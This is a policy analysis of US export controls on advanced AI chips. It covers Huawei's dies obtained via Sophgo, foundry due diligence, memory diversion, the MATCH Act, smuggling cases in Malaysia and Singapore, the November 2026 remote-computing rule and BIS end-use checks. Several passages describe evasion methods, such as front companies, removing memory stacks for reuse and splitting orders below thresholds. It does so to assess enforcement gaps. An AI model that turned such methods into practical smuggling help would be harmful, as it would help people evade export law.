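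These dies may have given China as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei's newer 910C combines two dies and has roughly four-fifths of an H100's rated speed. If all 3 million dies had ended up in working 910Cs, the total would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling through 2025. The real total must be lower, because some dies fail during packaging and Huawei needed memory for each processor. Estimates of China's domestic chip production may already include these processors, even though the silicon came from Taiwan.

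Customs officers had little chance of noticing, because Sophgo was a real chip designer and the wafers did contain integrated circuits from Taiwan. The important questions were what the finished processor could do and who would use it. TSMC was in a better position to ask them, partly because it had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910.

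### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry may not know how powerful its customer's finished product will be. It has the design file, but a contract may forbid it from analysing the confidential parts, and even an expert can struggle to calculate a chip's performance from the design. Also, a different company may package the chip.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the US performance limits. A customer could also order smaller dies and have a packaging firm combine them. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each might not worry the foundry, but the finished package would have 40 billion.

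The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging firm must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, and so needs a licence to go anywhere in the world, unless someone reliable vouches for it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the presumption covers all logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced technology. It therefore covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

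There are three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer vouches for its performance. The designer must be "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted it, or "authorised", meaning that it meets certain conditions while it waits for approval.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.
- An approved packaging firm confirms the same thing.

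The transistor limit is between 30 billion and 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. BIS chose transistor counts and manufacturing technology because companies can check them more easily than performance. The foundry knows which technology it used, and the packaging firm knows how many dies it put together.

BIS's first lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packaging firms. Authorised designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and their ultimate parent cannot be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must fill in a form about each authorised designer, with questions such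 as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether a customer seems to be paying too much.

Authorised status is meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, more than eight months after the original deadline. Those that apply can keep their authorised status for only 180 days afterwards.

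The rule would have made Sophgo's order much harder to place, because a Chinese designer can't be approved or authorised. Until recently, though, such a designer could use the second and third routes if its chips had few enough transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows those routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster. The remaining options depend on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

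The weakness of a test based on headquarters is that a front company will lie about its parent. In June 2026 two senators asked BIS to stop overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from ordering custom AI chips. Experts had warned that recent BIS guidance on sales to such subsidiaries did not cover these orders (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), a Reuters story). A stricter test helps if the subsidiary admits who owns it, but otherwise the foundry has to investigate its customer, much as a server maker does.

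For much of 2026 it was also unclear whether the foundry rule was fully in force. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. The House committee chairman warned that foundries might conclude they could ignore the checks, though as far as he knew TSMC and others were still following them. BIS amended the presumption in November, which at least made clear that it considers the presumption valid.

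CSIS also points out that a harmless chip can need a licence just because nobody acceptable to BIS will vouch for it, so small designers may lose sales even if they have done nothing wrong. That drawback is easier to justify after the Sophgo case, in which one apparently ordinary customer obtained millions of dies. The rule also creates relatively little work for customs officers, because only a few foundries can make such chips and BIS can check their records more easily than it can search every crate leaving Taiwan.

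### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to get data quickly enough. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are among the few companies that can make this memory in large quantities.

A BIS (2024) rule put high-bandwidth memory under ECCN 3A090.c and required compliance from 31 December 2024. TechInsights later found older high-bandwidth memory and TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the samples contained components from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

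This does not prove that anyone smuggled the memory, because Huawei may have used stocks that it or its suppliers bought before the control. The memory's age fits that explanation. A manufacturing date after 2024 would be better evidence of diversion, though investigators would still need sales records to find out who was responsible.

The control also treats memory differently inside another product. 3A090.c generally does not cover a package that combines memory with a logic chip whose main function is processing. BIS then looks at the processor's performance, which may be well below the limits. A company could buy such packages, remove the memory and put it next to a much more powerful processor. The memory stacks are normally difficult to remove undamaged, but a cooperating packaging firm could attach them with solder that melts easily.

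A customs officer would see a correctly described processor with memory attached. Even the memory manufacturer might see only a sale to a legitimate chip designer. It would be more likely to notice something wrong if it compared the memory's value with the processor's, since there is little reason to put expensive memory beside a very cheap chip. The foundry due diligence rule helps a little, because its transistor limits depend partly on whether a package contains high-bandwidth memory.

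Stopping this kind of diversion could limit Huawei's production even if it has plenty of dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but Huawei can't turn those dies into useful AI processors without enough memory. Memory stacks are far easier to hide than the machines that make them.

### When China restricts the exports

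China also restricts goods that other countries need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. Gallium goes into some radio and power chips, germanium into fibre optics and infrared equipment, and antimony into flame retardants and ammunition. China banned exports of all three to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025.

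Some antimony apparently kept reaching the United States through third countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and Chinese customs data showed that both had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony.

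The figures are suggestive, but they don't show that the same material travelled the whole way. A smelter in Thailand can process ore from elsewhere, and buyers in both countries may have had other reasons to import more from China.

Still, the pattern makes it less likely that chips leak only because American enforcement is unusually weak. Chinese customs officers could inspect the antimony as it left Chinese ports, an advantage the United States lacks with most Nvidia chips, which start their journey in Taiwan. But antimony is easy to divide and mix with material from other sources, and the ban gave foreign buyers a reason to pay more. These factors probably matter more to a smuggler than which government imposed the ban.

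The antimony trade is also easier to see in the statistics. An American importer generally breaks no US law by buying Chinese antimony from Thailand, so it can declare the shipment openly. Chinese import records may help trace AI servers for the same reason.

### The MATCH Act and allied controls

American controls on chipmaking tools work less well if Dutch and Japanese companies can sell China the same equipment. The Netherlands and Japan also require licences for advanced tools, but their rules do not fully match the American ones. Managers at Applied Materials were worried about competing sales in 2021, when foreign companies could quickly supply SMIC with most of the equipment Applied sold.

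The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to close the gap by aligning their controls with Washington's. If they didn't, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' tools. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the bill targets immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon through a thin layer of water. It also covers support for machines already in China.

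The restrictions on servicing chipmaking tools could matter as much as the ban on selling them. A chip factory needs spare parts and expert help, so a toolmaker can reduce the output of machines it sold years ago by withdrawing its engineers. Nvidia cannot do the same to an H100 in a Chinese data centre, which may run for years without its help. A servicing ban would also increase demand for smuggled parts and give Chinese engineers more reason to learn to do the repairs themselves.

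The Dutch company ASML has the most to lose, because China accounts for about a fifth of its sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The bank JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). That is about half of China's current share, so the bank may expect ASML to keep some Chinese business or make up for lost sales elsewhere. The Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose sales.

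ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools (快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026)). The objection is serious because Chinese toolmakers will win customers more easily if those customers can no longer buy from ASML. But China already has strong reasons to develop its own tools, and ASML has a financial interest in the argument. The bill's supporters could reasonably accept faster Chinese development in exchange for several years of lower chip production. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace the machines, which neither side knows.

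The Dutch government objects that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export, and the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on controls through consultation. The objection also matters in practice, because the United States would need Dutch cooperation to inspect ASML's records or learn which parts the company's engineers take to China.

The bill has gained support in Congress but may not pass this year. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill despite significant opposition from the technology industry. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But IO+'s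 *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had since said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes, which could delay it until next year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to visit Washington that week to argue against it.

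## Transit countries and licences by destination

The Dutch government responded to the MATCH Act by saying that each country should decide what its own companies export. Malaysia and Singapore take a similar view of AI chips. Their customs officers need a breach of local law to hold a shipment, even if it breaks an American rule.

### What local law can stop

Most trading countries keep a list of strategic goods, such as missile parts and certain machine tools, that require an export permit. Many take their lists from agreements between governments, mainly the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States set its performance limits for AI chips on its own, so a country that copies the agreed lists may have no entry that covers an H100.

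A government can restrict unlisted goods with a catch-all control, which applies when an exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. Catch-all controls are flexible, but prosecutors may have to prove what the exporter knew.

Free zones make inspection less likely, because customs collects no duty there and traders often file simpler paperwork. National law still applies in the zone, and a government can require a permit for goods that are only passing through. Without such a requirement, an officer who finds correctly described AI servers on their way from Taiwan to Hong Kong may have no grounds to stop them.

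Describing goods falsely is usually a customs offence, whatever the goods are. If no export offence applies, prosecutors can sometimes use fraud law against a buyer who lied to get the servers.

### Malaysia's permit and the airport seizures

Malaysia had no permit rule for AI chips in 2024, when one of Greg Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian official about servers that had gone on to China. It introduced one on 14 July 2025. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement by the trade ministry (MITI), requires a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips.

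US-origin AI chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, so the trade ministry relied on a catch-all control, Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item that they know or have reason to suspect someone will misuse. The ministry said it was closing regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

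The announcement seems broader than the law behind it. It covers every shipment of the chips, while Section 12 depends on what the trader knew or suspected, so one who claims to have suspected nothing might have a defence. Adding the chips to the list would probably remove that defence.

The phrase "US origin" is also a problem because a processor made in Taiwan is Taiwanese under the usual customs tests. Malaysian officers appear to read the phrase more broadly. On 15 October 2026 they found 30 AI servers, declared as electrical components, in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. According to Fortune, the servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another without the required permit. A court might read "US origin" more narrowly, but the false description would still be a problem for the trader.

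AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) puts the value of the October seizure at 49.5 million ringgit, or about $12.2 million. Customs linked it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including a shipment of 72 servers that officers seized in June. That shipment had also passed through the airport's free zone without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, more than twice the value of the June ones, possibly because they contained newer chips.

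Customs said the syndicate used Malaysia as a transit point so that the servers would face no restrictions on the way to their next destination. It has not disclosed that destination, so there is no public proof that the servers were going to China.

The two seizures totalled 102 servers, or 816 chips if each held eight. That is less than one day's smuggling at the average rate implied by Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2024 and 2025. This comparison is a poor measure of how well the permit works, because Epoch AI's figure covers all routes into China and the seizures may have deterred other shipments. But it does suggest that officers would have to seize far more servers to noticeably reduce China's supply.

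### Malaysia's duties and interests

Malaysia's trade ministry says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told data centres to comply with the new American restrictions. But on 1 December he asked in parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce them "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He has asked Washington for the importers' names. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports that the authorities lack proper records of chip customers.

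Johari's complaint is reasonable, but Malaysia could solve part of the problem itself. Its customs declarations name the importer, so a separate national code for AI servers would let it compile much of the list. An American list would also help, though it may not name the final buyers.

Malaysia also has a lot of money at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

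Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has tried to keep both American and Chinese investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept a ban on Chinese or other foreign companies investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. These conditions concern chips made in Malaysia, while the November 2026 rule mainly concerns chips shipped there, so accepting them would not settle whether a Malaysian data centre can serve Chinese customers.

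On 6 December Anwar called the American restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He has asked Johari and another minister to assess the impact.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has charged people with fraud and money laundering over servers that may contain Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the investigation began after an anonymous tip that companies were exporting such servers to Malaysia and possibly onward. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, and by November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

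The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges. He held senior positions at two companies that allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions from Aperia International, a Singaporean company. Police say Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. If every server held eight chips, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling into China. But police have not said where these servers ended up.

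A fraud charge lets prosecutors focus on the lie that got someone the servers. They do not necessarily have to trace each machine to a Chinese data centre or prove a breach of American law. But fraud requires a victim, and if the seller knows where the servers are going and helps to hide it, the buyer may not have deceived anyone under Singaporean law.

Prosecutors also need evidence from the seller, who may be abroad. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said the country asked Supermicro for help investigating the cloud company Megaspeed but received very little, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Singapore also sought information from the US government, but "not all of it was forthcoming," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November.

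Wong says Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to abuse it as a conduit. The two governments are working on a way for the United States to enforce its controls itself with Singapore's help, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). Teo noted that Singapore hosts about 6,000 American companies. Singapore's government wants to protect its reputation as a place to do business and keep its own users' access to advanced chips.

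Singapore also argues that its sales figures are misleading. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1% of the chips' use, according to 2025 figures cited in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the chips billed to Singapore but used elsewhere never entered the country. For example, a cloud company can pay through its Singapore office for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships to the United States.

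The explanation is plausible, so the 22% figure is poor evidence of smuggling through Singapore. Singaporean customs officers also cannot inspect servers that never land there, so the useful evidence in Singapore for those sales is in invoices and bank records.

### Taiwan at the start of the route

Taiwan has an earlier chance to stop diversion, because most advanced AI chips are made there. It has its own permit system for "strategic high-tech commodities", and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations. Taiwan also has a strong security interest in the controls, because China claims the island and has not ruled out using force to take it.

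In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over alleged illegal exports of AI servers. The case is important because Taiwanese investigators can reach people and records that American investigators may not. They can question a server maker's sales staff and compare the factory's records with the export declaration. Those indicted reportedly include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, which suggests that investigators looked beyond small resellers. The accusations remain unproven, and a single case gives little indication of how many shipments Taiwan misses.

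An officer at a Taiwanese airport still has a difficult job, because the first delivery is often genuine.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2026 guidance

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control AI chips almost everywhere by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule largely exempted 18 close allies, kept tight restrictions on China and other embargoed countries, and set quotas for most of the rest. Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries under quotas each had a basic quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,832 TPP each. Approved data-centre companies could get more, and small buyers could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models.

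In May 2025, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A worldwide system would have left smugglers fewer uncontrolled countries to use. But it would have restricted buyers in many countries with no known smuggling, and smugglers could still have split large orders among several shell companies.

Abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule left room for dispute over whether sellers still needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS had required one since 2023, wherever in the world the subsidiary was, but the rule had absorbed the earlier requirement into its worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts of the abandoned rule remained valid.

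BIS confirmed in guidance at the end of May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries "even if the entities themselves are located outside" Macau and the D:5 countries. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cites an unnamed source's estimate that Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips through foreign subsidiaries. If that is right, these purchases could be as large as Epoch AI's middle estimate of all chip smuggling, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large number.

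It is debatable whether the guidance closed a legal loophole. The November 2026 rule describes the requirement for Chinese-owned companies as an existing one, which suggests that BIS had failed to enforce it or make it clear. Either way, the guidance does not cover a Malaysian-owned company that buys chips and rents them to a Chinese one.

### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule covers such companies by controlling both where chips go and whom a data centre serves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, though BIS issued it.

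Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement also covers in-country transfers, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to hand its H100 servers to another Malaysian company. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

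The new requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must instead meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without waiting for a licence, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there must wait for one.

This table shows how the main rules apply to several buyers, assuming that none is on the Entity List and that the seller knows the facts:

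| Buyer and use | Licence before 19 November 2026? | Licence now? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, local customers | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Johor, local customers | No | Yes |
| American company in Johor, local customers | No | No, if the seller reports the sale |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor | Yes | Yes |
| Indian company in Mumbai, local customers | No | No |
| Indian company in Mumbai that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI lab | Companies generally thought not | Yes |
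| American company in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI lab | Companies generally thought not | Yes |

The US exemption makes some sense as a way to reduce BIS's workload. American investigators can demand a US company's records and arrest its managers, which is much harder with a shell company in Thailand. But Hao Global, which admitted smuggling, was a Texas company, and a smuggler headquartered in the US is no less likely to lie. The exemption will work only if BIS reads the sellers' reports and checks unfamiliar buyers.

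The rule also contains an unusually broad threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also add foreign companies and people involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions would worry Malaysia because its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth about 233 billion ringgit, or $57 billion. The threat gives Malaysia and the other four countries a financial reason to inspect shipments that bring in no duty. But a government that fails to find smugglers is not necessarily tolerating them, and Washington has not given Malaysia the names it says it needs. The threat could also backfire if officials fear that announcing a seizure will make their country look complicit.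 Malaysia has so far publicised its seizures, presumably because it sees them as proof of good faith.

### The control on rented computing

BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on H100s in Malaysia even though sending it the same chips required a licence.

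The November rule avoids this by controlling the chips. A seller in any country needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

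That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, which together draw roughly 1 megawatt. The newer Nvidia B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit.

The threshold is low for a data centre but still allows substantial work. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 758 chips of similar speed. The five training runs that Unemployment Labs linked to Blackwell chips used on average about 1,300 to 1,850 chips each, four to six times the B200 threshold.

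A company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. The rule therefore counts the combined computing power of linked data centres that share resources and operate as one. Unconnected sites are much less useful for training one large model, though the company could still use them to answer users' questions or run separate experiments.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. If the owner starts providing Chinese companies with more remote computing than the threshold, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications for the remote-computing licence case by case.

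The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social networks show their users. This protects a large lawful business, since Malaysian data centres also serve e-commerce and social media companies. But chips used for recommendations can be switched to training a language model. Detecting the switch would require records of what the machines were running, which a data centre may not have if it rents out whole servers.

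### Will the trade move?

Research on tariffs and sanctions suggests that some chip smuggling will move to new routes. After the European Union restricted exports to Russia, new routes through neighbouring countries took two to four months to emerge. If chip smugglers react as quickly, new routes should appear between mid-January and mid-March 2027. Smugglers may need less time, because they can fly AI servers almost anywhere, whereas much of the trade with Russia went by road through countries in its customs union.

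BIS has blocked some of the alternative transit routes. According to Morrison Foerster, its rule restores earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include several Central Asian and Gulf states. But most buyers in India, the Philippines, Japan and Mexico still need no licence under the destination rule. C4ADS has already found shipments of restricted chips through India.

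Among unlisted countries, smugglers may prefer large markets to obscure ones because their orders would be more believable there. A seller should be suspicious if a new company in a country with hardly any data centres orders 500 servers, but the same order would be less surprising in India or Japan. Companies that relabelled Chinese goods chose Vietnam partly because its already growing export industry made the claimed origin believable.

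By the provincial measure, rerouted goods made up only 7.4% of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021, far less than the growth in trade suggested. An increase in server shipments to India in 2027 could likewise come mostly from lawful projects that avoided Malaysia because of the new licences.

Some smugglers may stay where they are and apply for a licence with a false end user, form an American company to use the exemption, or move chips that are already in Malaysia. The licence requirement still makes naming a false end user riskier than before, because the smuggler has to lie to BIS as well as the seller and leaves a record that investigators can check.

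The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries lets BIS respond when the trade shifts to new routes. If BIS waits for criminal cases to reveal a new route, it may act years too late. Monthly trade figures would give earlier but less reliable evidence, and acting on them would sometimes mean restricting a country whose data-centre boom was genuine.

### What lawful buyers pay

Supporters of the rule can point out that someone now has to name the buyer to BIS before chips leave for a high-risk country, unless they are going to an American company. In the Malaysian and Singaporean cases, investigators had to reconstruct the sales afterwards, often without the seller's help. Critics can reply that most buyers in the five countries are probably honest and that, judging by the trade figures, most of the AI hardware shipped to Malaysia probably did not go on to China.

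For an honest buyer, waiting for a licence may cost more than applying for one. A 1995 executive order requires US agencies to settle licence applications or refer them to the president within 90 days, but time spent waiting for information can be excluded from that limit. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company plans to rent out 8,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. A 90-day delay would postpone 8,000 × $2 × 24 × 90, or about $35 million, of revenue. Meanwhile, the company would keep paying for its building and power connection, and the chips would have to compete with newer ones by the time they arrived.

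Uncertainty adds to the burden. Commerce issued the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect three days after it appeared on 16 November, though a 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way. The usual argument for speed is that advance warning would have let smugglers stock up. That argument is strongest for the destination licences and weaker for existing rental contracts, because those chips were already installed.

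Malaysia has asked the United States to explain how the licences work and what data centres may provide to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for companies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

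Investors have become more cautious. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. A former project manager in Shanghai said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess. Some of the capacity may never have been real, because operators sometimes reserve electricity long before they have customers.

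The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over Malaysian, Singaporean and Japanese ones, which supporters could defend as a fair reward for being easier to supervise. But the United States needs the help of customs officers and police in those three countries. Fast licences for buyers with a good record would make it easier for their governments to justify that help at home, and Singapore's talks with Washington about "trusted access" seem to seek something similar.

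### Renting instead of smuggling

Before November, renting was often a better choice than smuggling for a Chinese company that could use computers abroad. In the 2024 deal for 300 smuggled servers, each eight-H100 server cost about $400,000. Renting one all year at $2 per chip-hour costs 8 × $2 × 8,760, or about $140,000. The buyer would need nearly three years of constant use to recover the price of the smuggled server, even before paying for electricity and repairs. The buyer would also have no warranty and no easy way to return faulty chips.

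Lawful renting therefore probably kept some demand away from smugglers. If the November rule works, part of that demand will return to the black market and push up prices there, giving smugglers more money for bribes and shell companies. If only trade were controlled, a Chinese company that could not get smuggled chips could rent them instead. This is the best argument for restricting trade and renting at the same time.

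Critics could argue that the United States should prefer renting, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer or record its use, while nobody in Washington can switch off an H100 in a Chinese data centre. Supporters can answer that renting gave Chinese labs access to far more computing power than they could easily smuggle, and that the ability to cut them off was of little use while BIS treated the service as lawful. The reported 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance in Malaysia would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, or roughly 14% of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

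Case-by-case licences could preserve some of the benefits of renting if BIS approved limited uses and required data centres to keep records. If BIS refused nearly every application, Chinese companies would have more reason to smuggle chips or to rent through front companies that hide their owners. Like server makers, data centres would then have to find out who their customers really are.

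## Checking the end user: inspections and delivery records

The new licences give BIS the names of many buyers in the five high-risk countries, but these are useful only if someone can confirm that the buyers received the servers and still have them. BIS does this through end-use checks, which are inspections to establish whether the declared user has an item and uses it as declared. Pre-licence checks take place before BIS approves a sale, and post-shipment verifications after delivery.

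### How an end-use check works

To choose whom to visit, BIS staff follow up tips and look for warning signs in licence applications and export filings, such as a new company placing a very large order. Many sales from Taiwan to Malaysia used to involve neither an application nor a filing, so BIS had to learn of them some other way.

American officials need the owner's permission, and usually the host government's, to enter a building in another country. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. Under a policy BIS adopted in 2022, if a government stalled a check for 60 days, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move to put the company on the Entity List.

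At the site, the inspector asks for purchase records and compares the serial numbers on the machines with those on the seller's invoice. Counting the server cases isn't enough, because a case may be empty. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions companies that took the AI processors out of servers after an inspection. The inspector also needs to check whether the servers are running and ask who uses them.

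BIS then rates the check. An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation, and BIS can refuse later licences or add the company to the Entity List. If officials can't establish the facts, BIS rates the check "unverified" and can put the company on the Unverified List. A company on that list can't use licence exceptions and has to sign a statement about its intended use before it buys controlled goods that need no licence.

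BIS does not always complete these last steps. In a May 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and that inspectors had not given their evidence to supervisors for review. Staff did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable rating or finish enforcement action after an unverified one. The office also criticised how BIS picks high-risk shipments. BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. Weak procedures would cause the same problems at a data centre in Johor, although the audit was not about AI chips.

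### Checks, officers and money

BIS carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced by congress.wiki. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If 11 officers did all those checks, each would have to complete one every two working days.

Officials from outside BIS carry out some of these checks. In a report on firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had given no guidance to the Commerce Department trade staff who do checks on its behalf, so it could not be sure that they were qualified or impartial. Their main job is to help American companies sell abroad, which can conflict with investigating those companies' customers.

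A June audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. If BIS picked 1% of shipments at random and a smuggler divided the goods among 20 shipments, the chance that BIS would check at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. BIS should do better by picking suspicious shipments, so the criticism of its selection methods is probably more worrying than the 1% figure.

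The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose cases that look risky, so this share is not an estimate of how many arms exports are diverted. The same caution will apply to BIS's figures. These should become easier to find, because a law described in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* requires BIS to report every year on end-use checks involving listed companies.

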